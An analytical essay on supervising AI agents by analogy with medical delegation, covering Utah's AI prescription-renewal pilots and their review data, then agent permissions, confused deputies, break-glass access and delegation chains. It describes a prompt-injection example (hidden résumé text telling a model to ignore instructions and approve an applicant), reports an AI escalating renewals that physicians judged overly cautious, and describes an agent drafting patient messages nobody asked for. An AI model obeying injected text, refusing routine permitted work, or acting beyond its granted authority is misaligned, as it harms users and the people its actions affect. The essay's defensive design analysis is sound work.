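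Professional bodies question whether AI should practice at all. The American College of Physicians wants it limited to supporting physicians' decisions. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an article reproduced on the investment firm Khosla Ventures' website, disputes that view. Both sides have an economic interest in the answer, which is a reason to rely on trials in which independent clinicians judge the results.

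Since software has no career to lose, the penalty for a suspended license has to fall on the company that sells or uses it.

### Who could supervise an agent outside medicine

A medical director understands the treatment, decides who may give it and can stop them. Some other occupations have a comparable person. American brokerage firms must assign each broker to a qualified supervisor, and lawyers can face discipline for failing to supervise their assistants. But most agents do work that no licensed profession oversees, such as answering customers or managing servers. A company then has several imperfect candidates:

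| Candidate | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The manager of the department that uses the agent | Knows the work and can tell a good decision from a bad one | May gain from promoting the agent too soon |
| The engineer who runs the agent | Can read the logs and switch it off | May not know whether a refund or a contract is right |
| The AI's developer | Knows the model and its test results | Does not know the company's customers, and profits from wider use |
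| The employee who gives the agent a task | Knows what the task is for | May see only one copy's work and lack time to check it |

The department manager should usually sign the orders, because writing a good order requires knowing the work. The manager should have written authority to refuse to promote the agent, even if executives want the savings. An engineer can shut the agent down at the manager's request. Other trained employees can answer the agent's requests, just as the physician on the radio need not be the one who approved the protocol. Someone outside the department should review the samples, since the manager may be reluctant to find fault with an agent that is saving money.

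The manager should answer for decisions they control, such as signing a careless order or ignoring bad reviews. If the company also blames the manager for errors that no reasonable supervisor could have prevented, it will struggle to find competent people willing to sign orders.

The company itself should compensate customers harmed by its agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. An agent is not an employee, so the rule that makes employers liable for their staff does not strictly apply, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

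The company may then try to recover the money from the developer, for example if an update made the agent fail at a task that the earlier version had passed a test on. Software contracts often limit such claims to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a company that pays $50,000 a year for an agent could recover no more than $50,000, even if the agent's mistake cost its customers $2 million.

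## Utah's trial of staged prescribing by AI

Utah has tried this kind of delegation on real patients. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI chatbot from Doctronic, a company that also sells video visits with physicians. In the first phase of the trial, physicians review every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the AI does well, they will review fewer.

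### How the state set its rules aside

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

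The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the trial. Despite its title, it is the final text, signed in October 2025. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews prescriptions as agreed. The promise lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic must still obey federal law, and patients keep their right to sue.

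The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192 drugs. The list includes common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives, but no controlled drugs. The AI may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

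### From a request to the pharmacy

A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, how well it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It also asks whether the patient has had any blood tests that the drug calls for.
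4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI must also escalate when it finds conflicting information, when symptoms suggest a complication from the drug, or when a case is too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. A program can easily detect a dose that differs from the database, but complexity is harder to detect, and the agreement lets the company set the threshold for it.

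### Three phases

The agreement moves from prior to later to sampled review:

- In phase one, physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but afterward.
- In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyze escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

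The signed agreement counts 250 patients overall, and its phase two covers every decision. Some published accounts differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both report that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but in April 2026 the state described phase two as the agreement does.

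Whether the 250 patients are counted per class or overall matters for the riskier drugs. The list has nine classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 prior reviews. If the count is overall and one in 50 patients asked for a blood thinner, physicians would see about five such patients before phase two.

The agreement names the measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to phase two. Reaching 250 patients is therefore not enough to advance, and outsiders cannot tell what results would be.

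Public reports confirm the pilot's progress only as far as phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was in that phase seven months into the partnership. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The service was apparently still running in mid-November, which suggests that the state extended the original 12-month term.

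### The results so far

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

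The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| The first physician did not agree, but the second did | 4 |
| Neither physician agreed | 2 |
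| The AI escalated, and physicians thought it was right to | 19 |
| The AI escalated, and physicians thought it was too cautious | 9 |

In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures for January through September. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most about 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages probably have different denominators, because a request can fail before the AI reaches a clinical decision, for example if the drug isn't on the list or the patient gives up on the identity check.

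The low completion rate weakens the argument for the pilot, which is that patients can get their medicines more easily. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The office had planned most measurements of benefit for later phases. People had told the office they liked that the service was always available and worked in several languages.

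The October figures also include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and that both reviewing physicians rejected. If physicians reviewed every renewal the AI completed, these 13 were at least 2.2% of the completed renewals. In phase one, a physician can stop such a renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase three, physicians would review a 5% to 10% sample, which would include about one of the 13. The other 12 or so would reach the pharmacy without a physician's review.

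### What agreement with the company's doctors can show

The 97% figure is evidence that the AI rarely recommends a renewal that a physician with the same information would refuse. An AI that did badly on this test would clearly be unfit to prescribe alone. But the figure is weaker evidence that the renewals are safe.

One reason is the way Doctronic counts agreement. A second physician looks at a case only if the first one disagrees with the AI, so the second look can only raise the score. Suppose a physician fails to notice a bad renewal with probability *m*, and the two physicians judge independently. The chance that a bad renewal counts as agreement is then

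m + (1 − m)m = 1 − (1 − m)²

If *m* is 0.3, a single reviewer would wrongly approve 30 of 100 bad renewals. Under the two-physician rule, 51 of them would count as agreement. The rule also lets a second opinion correct first reviewers who are too strict. Doctronic could keep that benefit and remove the bias by also sending a random share of the approved cases to a second physician.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. For example, a woman who takes metformin for diabetes may feel well, and the pharmacy database may show that she collects her pills on time, even though her kidneys have worsened since her last visit. If nobody asks for her latest blood test, the AI and both physicians may agree to renew a drug that has become risky for her.

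Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the company has a commercial interest in reaching phase three. The physicians may have been honest, but independent reviewers would be more convincing, especially if they decided each case before seeing the AI's recommendation. The state has started its own review with 10 volunteer clinicians.

The company also reports no adverse events. Physicians checked the renewals during phase one, so a good safety record from that phase cannot show how the AI would do alone. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of. A patient whose kidneys fail months later will probably go to a hospital, where doctors may never connect the illness with a $4 renewal.

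To find out whether renewals harm patients, researchers would have to follow those patients. They could compare the patients' hospital visits and blood tests over the next year with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, such a study could detect only large differences.

Addressing the complaint that the AI is too cautious could make it less safe. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Most of the nine overly cautious escalations in every 100 requests probably only delayed patients. An AI adjusted to avoid them might also approve some of the 19 requests that it was right to escalate. The earlier agreement rate would not reveal this because it was measured on the more cautious version.

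### Legion Health and the October pilots

Utah's second agreement, a 12-month deal signed with Legion Health in mid-March 2026, has clearer pass marks. The company's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the AI may not diagnose patients, start or switch drugs, or change a dose.

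According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI may not handle controlled drugs, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. It must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. These triggers are much more specific than "clinical complexity," so a tester can write a case for each one and check that the AI stops.

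Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They must then agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second, where it would average 30 disagreements. The second stage is therefore much better at catching a mediocre system, but it does so after the prescriptions have gone to pharmacies.

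Doctronic's 97% would not meet Legion's first gate, and its 91% on first reviews alone would fall far short. The two companies may define disagreement differently, and nearly 200 kinds of drug are harder to judge than a few psychiatric ones. Utah could still have given Doctronic a numerical gate and specified what counts as a disagreement.

In October the state announced three more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, lets an AI write a patient's first prescription instead of only renewing one. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with acne send images of their face and answer questions in an app, and the AI chooses among treatments the program approved in advance. The pilot offers only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that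 prices start at $4.99 a month.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of 192 common drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin |
| Prior review | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
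| Sampled review | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure set | Above 98%, then above 99% | Not reported |

Nolla's AI does the hardest of these tasks, because a first prescription requires a diagnosis, yet it needs the fewest reviewed patients before it works alone. The low risk of the treatments partly justifies this. A poor choice of acne cream usually does much less harm than a poorly managed blood thinner, and the patient can stop using the cream. Limiting the AI to a fixed set of treatments also makes mistakes less dangerous, just as a naloxone spray's single measured dose does.

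Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96%, they would disagree with about 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage. Some of those disagreements would be matters of preference, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams.

The other two pilots had not started by early October. August AI will authorize routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Utah announced the new pilots together with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

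Utah's trial went from renewals to first prescriptions in about nine months. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, had warned of such expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but has seen approval for one use of AI quickly lead to much wider use. Doctronic hopes to add injected drugs, such as some diabetes medicines, once it has shown that the system is safe.

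### The medical board's objection

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that the board learned of the pilot from news reports in January. At a March meeting, Smith feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that renewing prescriptions is a job for licensed practitioners and that the state had put residents at risk by not consulting the board.

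The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role is only advisory. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and evaluate later proposals. The AI office has since set up a working group with the board.

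The reply is persuasive about phase one, as long as the physicians read carefully. It answers the board's concern about later phases less fully, since prescriptions will then reach pharmacies before a physician has seen them. The state's promise to require consistent safety before those phases begin would be more reassuring if the state had said how it would measure safety.

The board's knowledge also proved useful. Outside clinicians had persuaded Doctronic to drop several risky drugs before launch, but flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, stayed on the list. After members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide. The memorandum is dated 6 May, about two weeks after the board's letter. If the state had consulted the boards earlier,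 it might have removed the drug before the first patient used the service.

Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that the state should suspend the program and redesign it. He worries that the trial may harm patients and still produce data too poor to learn from. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug safety publication, argues that medical boards rather than commerce departments should decide when AI may assist in patient care. Medical boards have the relevant expertise, although physicians also have a financial interest in who may prescribe.

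### Blood tests the AI cannot see

Jaiswal and colleagues published the most detailed medical criticism in August, in the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in Doctronic's public materials to show that the AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. They object to relying on escalation because "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

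The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had accepted in its May memo that a full medical record might reveal new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, none of which reliably appears in pharmacy records. But it argued that this information is often missing in ordinary care too. Utah pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, and busy clinics may approve renewals with little individual review.

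The memo concedes that the comparison has limits. An emergency physician without the record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, but Doctronic's AI can do neither. It also treats long-term conditions, where changes over time matter most. A pharmacist's emergency refill usually keeps the patient supplied until a prescriber can be reached, while a Doctronic renewal replaces the prescriber's decision.

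The office considered requiring patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit. It decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and those patients may benefit most from easier renewals. It recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to do one or the other, and record why any patients decline.

The office proposed firm conditions for a few riskier drugs. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding and send any positive answer to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. Doctronic would also need current laboratory results on file. Chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

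Setting conditions drug by drug makes more sense than one rule for the whole list, since a missing blood test matters much more for some drugs than for others. But the memo defends the softer general rule partly by stating that Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office's own proposals for apixaban and chlorthalidone undermine that argument. Nonalgorithmic also names the thyroid drug levothyroxine and a heart failure drug on the list as needing blood tests for safe use. The office should extend its firm conditions to all such drugs.

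### Who answers for a bad renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that it has become unclear who is responsible for a wrong renewal. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify one clinician who has a license and an insurer. With Doctronic, the patient may have to consider the company, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state and the pharmacy. The patient may also have accepted terms that make a claim harder.

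In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to those terms, under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, reasoning that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes physicians to malpractice claims. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported a cap on damages, along with a requirement for individual arbitration, but they may have written before any revision.

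The route to compensation is therefore clearer than the criticism suggests. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, so the company is the obvious party to sue. A patient would still have to overcome the terms and prove negligence.

Professional discipline is a larger gap. The agreement protects clinicians from state discipline if they are only the named prescriber on a renewal and do not deal directly with the patient or another provider. In phase three, a patient could receive a prescription in the name of a clinician who never read it. If the renewal was a mistake, the patient might win damages from Doctronic, but the state would not discipline the clinician just for being the named prescriber.

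### Bressman's case for a common standard

In April, Eric Bressman (2026), who wants states to license AI much as they license clinicians, criticized the pilot in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. He objects that companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study the results only after deployment, though he does not oppose AI prescribing as such. He compares this process with American medicine before the 1910 Flexner Report, which exposed how widely medical schools varied and led to uniform training standards.

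The agreements partly support him. Doctronic and Legion need the same numbers of reviewed cases, while Nolla needs fewer. Legion had two numerical pass marks and Doctronic had none. Some variation makes sense because the companies' drugs carry different risks, but the state has published no formula linking risk to the number of cases. However, a national standard could take years, and a small trial in which physicians review every case is a reasonable way to learn what it should contain.

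Bressman also argues that Doctronic's AI meets the definition of a medical device in the Food and Drug Administration's guidance. Doctronic and Utah regard renewing prescriptions as the practice of medicine, which states control. A Utah waiver cannot suspend federal law, as Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology when discussing Nolla. The agency had not commented publicly on the Doctronic pilot when Bressman wrote, so the companies have been operating without a clear answer on whether federal device rules apply.

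### What Utah copied and what it left out

Utah's trial copies the main parts of a standing order. The AI can renew only drugs on a fixed list, must check set conditions before each renewal, and must call a physician in specified situations. Supervision is supposed to loosen as evidence supports it. The system must also log every decision so that a reviewer can trace it.

Utah's trial left out the medical director. Doctronic's chief executive and two state officials signed the agreement, but no physician signed it as the person who approves the AI's protocol and decides whether the AI may practice. Doctronic's physicians act as supervising providers when they review renewals or take over escalated cases. But the company proposed the drug list and the safety plan, employs or contracts the reviewers, and profits when the AI advances to the next stage.

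The AI also did not have to pass an outside examination before treating its first patient. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. It tested diagnosis and treatment in urgent care, while the pilot depends on detecting when a long-term drug is no longer suitable.

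The trial also lacks local approval, which lets a hospital forbid an act that the state allows. Doctronic deals directly with patients, and Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, told the medical board that individual physicians could not opt out. A cardiologist who wants to see a patient before the next renewal can therefore stop the AI from renewing the drug only by persuading the patient not to request a renewal from it.

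The state can change or cancel the pilot, but the agreement also doesn't specify any result that would return the AI from sampled review to review of every case. Doctronic expects to keep updating the system, but an update does not send it back to an earlier phase. If the company makes the AI less cautious, physicians should again review every affected renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, at least until they know what the new version approves that the old one would have escalated.

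## Where clinical authority differs from software permissions

Doctronic's AI and a paramedic both work under written conditions set in advance. But a paramedic needs a medical reason for each treatment, has a duty to treat, can lose their career, and has a lifetime of ordinary experience. A software permission usually involves none of these. It can, however, stop an act before it happens, which a physician's signature cannot.

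### Blocking an act or punishing it later

In June 2019 Roy Vanderberg, a paramedic in Queensland, Australia, was helping a woman give birth. He mistook a ridge of skin on the baby's head for the umbilical cord and thought the baby's life was in danger, so he performed an episiotomy, a cut that widens the vaginal opening. The cut was unnecessary, and the ambulance service had not approved him to make it. He cut at the wrong angle, injured the woman and nicked the baby's scalp. He had not called the service's clinical advice line first, according to Australian Emergency Law's *Paramedic reprimanded for practice out of scope and incomplete paperwork* (2024).

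Nothing physically prevented him from making the cut, and the penalties came afterward. *Paramedic reprimanded for professional misconduct* (2024), published by Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health workers, reports that the ambulance service fired him in June 2020. Four years later, a tribunal reprimanded him and ordered further training and six months of mentoring.

Later punishment can also be light or never come. News From The States' *Emergency services agencies cited for using unlicensed personnel to treat patients* describes an Iowa worker who received a warning and a $250 fine for attempting an internal examination of a pregnant patient, which was outside his scope of practice. The state's emergency services bureau took no public action in any disciplinary case between January and August 2022. A spokesman explained that the bureau had no chief or compliance officer for part of that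 period.

Software can block an action before it happens. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic hospitals, describes how a hospital can give an agent a *credential*, a digital pass that the records system checks. The credential specifies which kinds of record the agent may read, for which patients and during which session. If the agent tries to change a medication list, the records system blocks the change, so the patient isn't harmed.

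This difference favors software, as long as the credential contains the limits that somebody approved. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe how a limit can disappear. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the company's policy records this correctly. But the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would let the agent send anything to anyone. To prevent this, the company has to make sure that

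effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

Sending the summary to Bob is in the first set but not the second, so the system fails the test even though every part works as its programmers intended. A company also has to repeat the test when a tool changes. For example, a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and settings stay the same.

Companies can also lose the advantage by granting too much access at the start. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that many commercial medical tools request broad access to records because that makes installation easier. It advises hospitals to negotiate for the minimum access the tool needs.

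### The reason for an act

Paramedics routinely give intravenous fluids, but they may do so only to treat patients under their service's orders. Jordan (2021), in *Eastern Iowa paramedics cited for giving IV fluids to drunk co-worker*, reports that Iowa cited three paramedics and an emergency medical technician for professional incompetency. State officials alleged that one of them had given another intravenous fluids for drunkenness while off duty, and that the others had neither prevented nor reported it.

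A software permission usually specifies what an agent may do, but not why. An agent allowed to read employees' pay records might open one to prepare a payslip, or because a stranger emailed to ask for the figure. The request to the records system looks the same in both cases.

Computer scientists call a program misled in this way a *confused deputy*. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, which turns written code into a form the computer can run.

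1. Tymshare let the compiler write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there.
2. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
3. Customers could name a file in which the compiler would put information about errors in their code.
4. One customer typed the name of the billing file.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

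The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use that file. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and customers would have to supply one for their output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

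Prompt injection creates the same problem in agents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One applicant's résumé contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, where an attacker typed commands into a form that expected a name or a date. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

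Hardy's solution also works less well for a language model than for a compiler. Tymshare's programmers could decide in advance which capability each part of the compiler would use, but an agent chooses which permission to use as it works, and an attacker's text can influence that choice.

David C recommends limiting the damage with conventional software. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions shrink to what that person could do. If U is the set of actions the user has allowed and S is the set open to the text's author, then

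usable permissions = U ∩ S

A job applicant cannot open the company's payroll files, so an agent that has just read an applicant's résumé cannot open them either. But scoring is the agent's task, so hidden text in the résumé could still lead it to give the applicant a high score. Someone has to check the scores separately.

The rule can also block useful work. Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to pay a plumber's emailed invoice. The plumber has no authority over the homeowner's bank account, so a strict version of the rule would stop the agent from paying after it read the invoice. Zhou and Zhang offer a more practical distinction between information that settles a choice within the user's instructions and information that would expand those instructions. The homeowner could allow one payment of up to $300 to the plumber's existing account. The agent could then take the amount from the invoice,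 but it would need the homeowner's approval to use new bank details listed there.

A source limited to short answers can still cause harm. If an agent asks whether it may release a confidential report, a "yes" could expose the whole document, so the program has to check that the reply came from someone with authority to approve the release.

Medics, like AI agents, can be misled. Police misled the paramedics in Elijah McClain's case, but the paramedics could have checked the police account by examining him. An agent needs a similar independent check, such as looking up a supplier's bank details in the company's own records. Checks and narrow permissions can reduce the risk of an agent being misled, but cannot eliminate it. David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

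### The duty to act

A paramedic on duty cannot avoid mistakes by declining to treat people. Massachusetts emergency crews must follow the state's treatment protocols and may be disciplined if they do not, according to *DPH v. McLean*, a case involving the state health department. A Pennsylvania law published by Counsel Stack protects crews from some lawsuits when they refuse a treatment that the patient wants but the protocols do not authorize, but one condition is that the crew first contacted a physician, who also refused to authorize it.

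Crews must also meet the standard of a reasonable paramedic, which the Colorado appeals court applied in McClain's case. A software permission creates no such duty. An agent permitted to disconnect a server during a break-in breaks no rule if it does nothing while the intruder copies every record. A company that reviews only its agent's actions may miss such failures. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 security alarms, acts on 400 and gets 4 of those actions wrong. Its error rate appears to be 1%. But if 30 of the 600 alarms it ignored were real attacks, it failed 34 times, and the review would miss 30 of them.

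Companies can fix this by writing duties as well as permissions. A duty needs an event that starts it, a required response and a deadline. For example, within five minutes of an alarm, the agent must block the connection, record why the alarm is false or call an engineer. A separate program can check that one of these happened in time, and reviewers can sample the alarms the agent dismissed. Companies also have to decide what counts as a good response, since agents have no profession whose ordinary practice sets the standard. They could start with what their own experienced engineers would have done.

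A vague duty can cause the opposite problem. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent that sorts messages to a clinic, infers that a test result needs attention, and drafts a message to the patient without being asked. An instruction to "make sure patients get the care they need" would encourage this. Requiring the agent to tell a nurse about the result is safer, because the agent can do that without taking on a new task.

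### Emergencies and breaking the glass

Medics may sometimes lawfully depart from a written protocol. Pennsylvania's statewide protocols (2023) let crews act within their scope of practice under either a protocol or a physician's direct order, so a physician who hears about an unusual case can order something the protocol leaves out. Under a Delaware law reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 9807 Paramedics*, paramedics who cannot reach a physician by voice may give any emergency care their certificate covers if the patient's life is in immediate danger, but they must still follow the state's protocols.

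Neither state lets a crew attempt something it is not qualified to do. Vanderberg sincerely thought he was saving a life, but whether that should have excused him is harder to settle. Australian Emergency Law, a legal blog, at first suggested that he should be judged on what he honestly and reasonably believed, and that he would have been a hero if he had been right. A reader replied that the woman was Vanderberg's patient and probably could not have given informed consent without knowing he had no training in the procedure. The blog accepted the criticism and apologized. The tribunal had found no lack of good faith but still thought a reprimand was necessary to deter others.

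The reader's objection also applies to agents. If an agent may exceed its permissions whenever it believes there is an emergency, the people it affects have no protection when it is wrong.

Many hospital software systems allow a controlled exception called *break-glass* access, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. A doctor treating an unconscious patient, for example, may urgently need a record that the system would normally withhold. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* explains that the user must enter additional proof of identity and a specific reason. Security or compliance staff monitor each use.

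Australia's national patient record system, My Health Record, has this function. Patients can lock their records with a code, and clinicians may override the lock to prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 instances in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The patient had set extra restrictions in only 8.2% of instances, so the rest involved no such restriction to override. The ANAO concluded that staff needed more training. This is plausible, because someone snooping in an unlocked record had no need to draw attention by using the emergency function.

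The people responsible for these overrides often did not know about them. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* describes a survey by Australia's privacy regulator of 300 clinics and pharmacies, chosen because they had used the function in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% said they had not used it that year, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Only 5% gave only unauthorized reasons for using the function. This suggests little deliberate abuse, but managers cannot report whether an override was justified if they don't know about it.

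Overrides can also become routine, as Rostad and Edsberg (2006) found when they examined a hospital's access logs in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. The logs were too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative standard phrases. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff used overrides to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

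*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on computerized medicine cabinets, reports that nurses often override the cabinet's lock when there is no emergency, some of them to avoid a queue, and so skip the pharmacist's check. The review suggests that prescribers could reduce these overrides by writing prescriptions on time. If late prescriptions are the real cause, this would help more than another warning about misuse.

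A company can give an agent emergency access, but it should leave the agent less discretion than a doctor has, because an attacker can write an email claiming that a life is at risk and the agent may believe it. The company should therefore allow the access only when other software can confirm the emergency, for example through a temperature sensor or a fire alarm. The access should cover named actions, expire within minutes and trigger an immediate notice to a person who did not set the agent's task. If the agent uses it every week, the company should treat that as a fault in the ordinary rules. Rostad and Edsberg found that when staff gave informative reasons in the hospital's log, those reasons suggested how they could get the access they needed without an exception.

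### Passing authority on

A nurse may ask an aide to take a patient's temperature, but American nursing guidance generally does not let the nurse delegate clinical judgment or let the aide pass the task to someone else. Shared Health's *EMS Work Scope (Medical Functions & Procedures)* (2024), from the Canadian province of Manitoba, also restricts delegation. An advanced care paramedic may delegate a procedure outside a colleague's routine work only in pressing circumstances, once, and for one patient. The procedure must also be within the colleague's scope of practice and competence. In terms of the four sets, K briefly gains one act, while E and L stay the same.

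An agent can start other agents in seconds, and those agents can start more. An agent organizing a conference might use a second agent to search for hotels and a third to write to the guests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the user's limits can be lost as agents delegate work. The first agent summarizes the task, and the second receives only part of it. The second then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the tool cannot confirm that the user wanted the request.

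A record of who delegated to whom solves only part of the problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that widely used login standards can record a chain of delegation without reducing the authority at each step. The hotel agent might then have all of the first agent's permissions, including permission to email the guests.

Researchers are developing *authenticated delegation*, in which each agent carries proof of who authorized it and for what. *AgentCap* (2026) describes one version, based on digitally signed tokens:

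1. A central program issues the first agent a token that lists its permissions.
2. If the agent delegates a task, it creates a new token with the same permissions or fewer and signs it. The system treats a token with wider permissions as invalid.
3. A separate rule states which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how long the chain may become.
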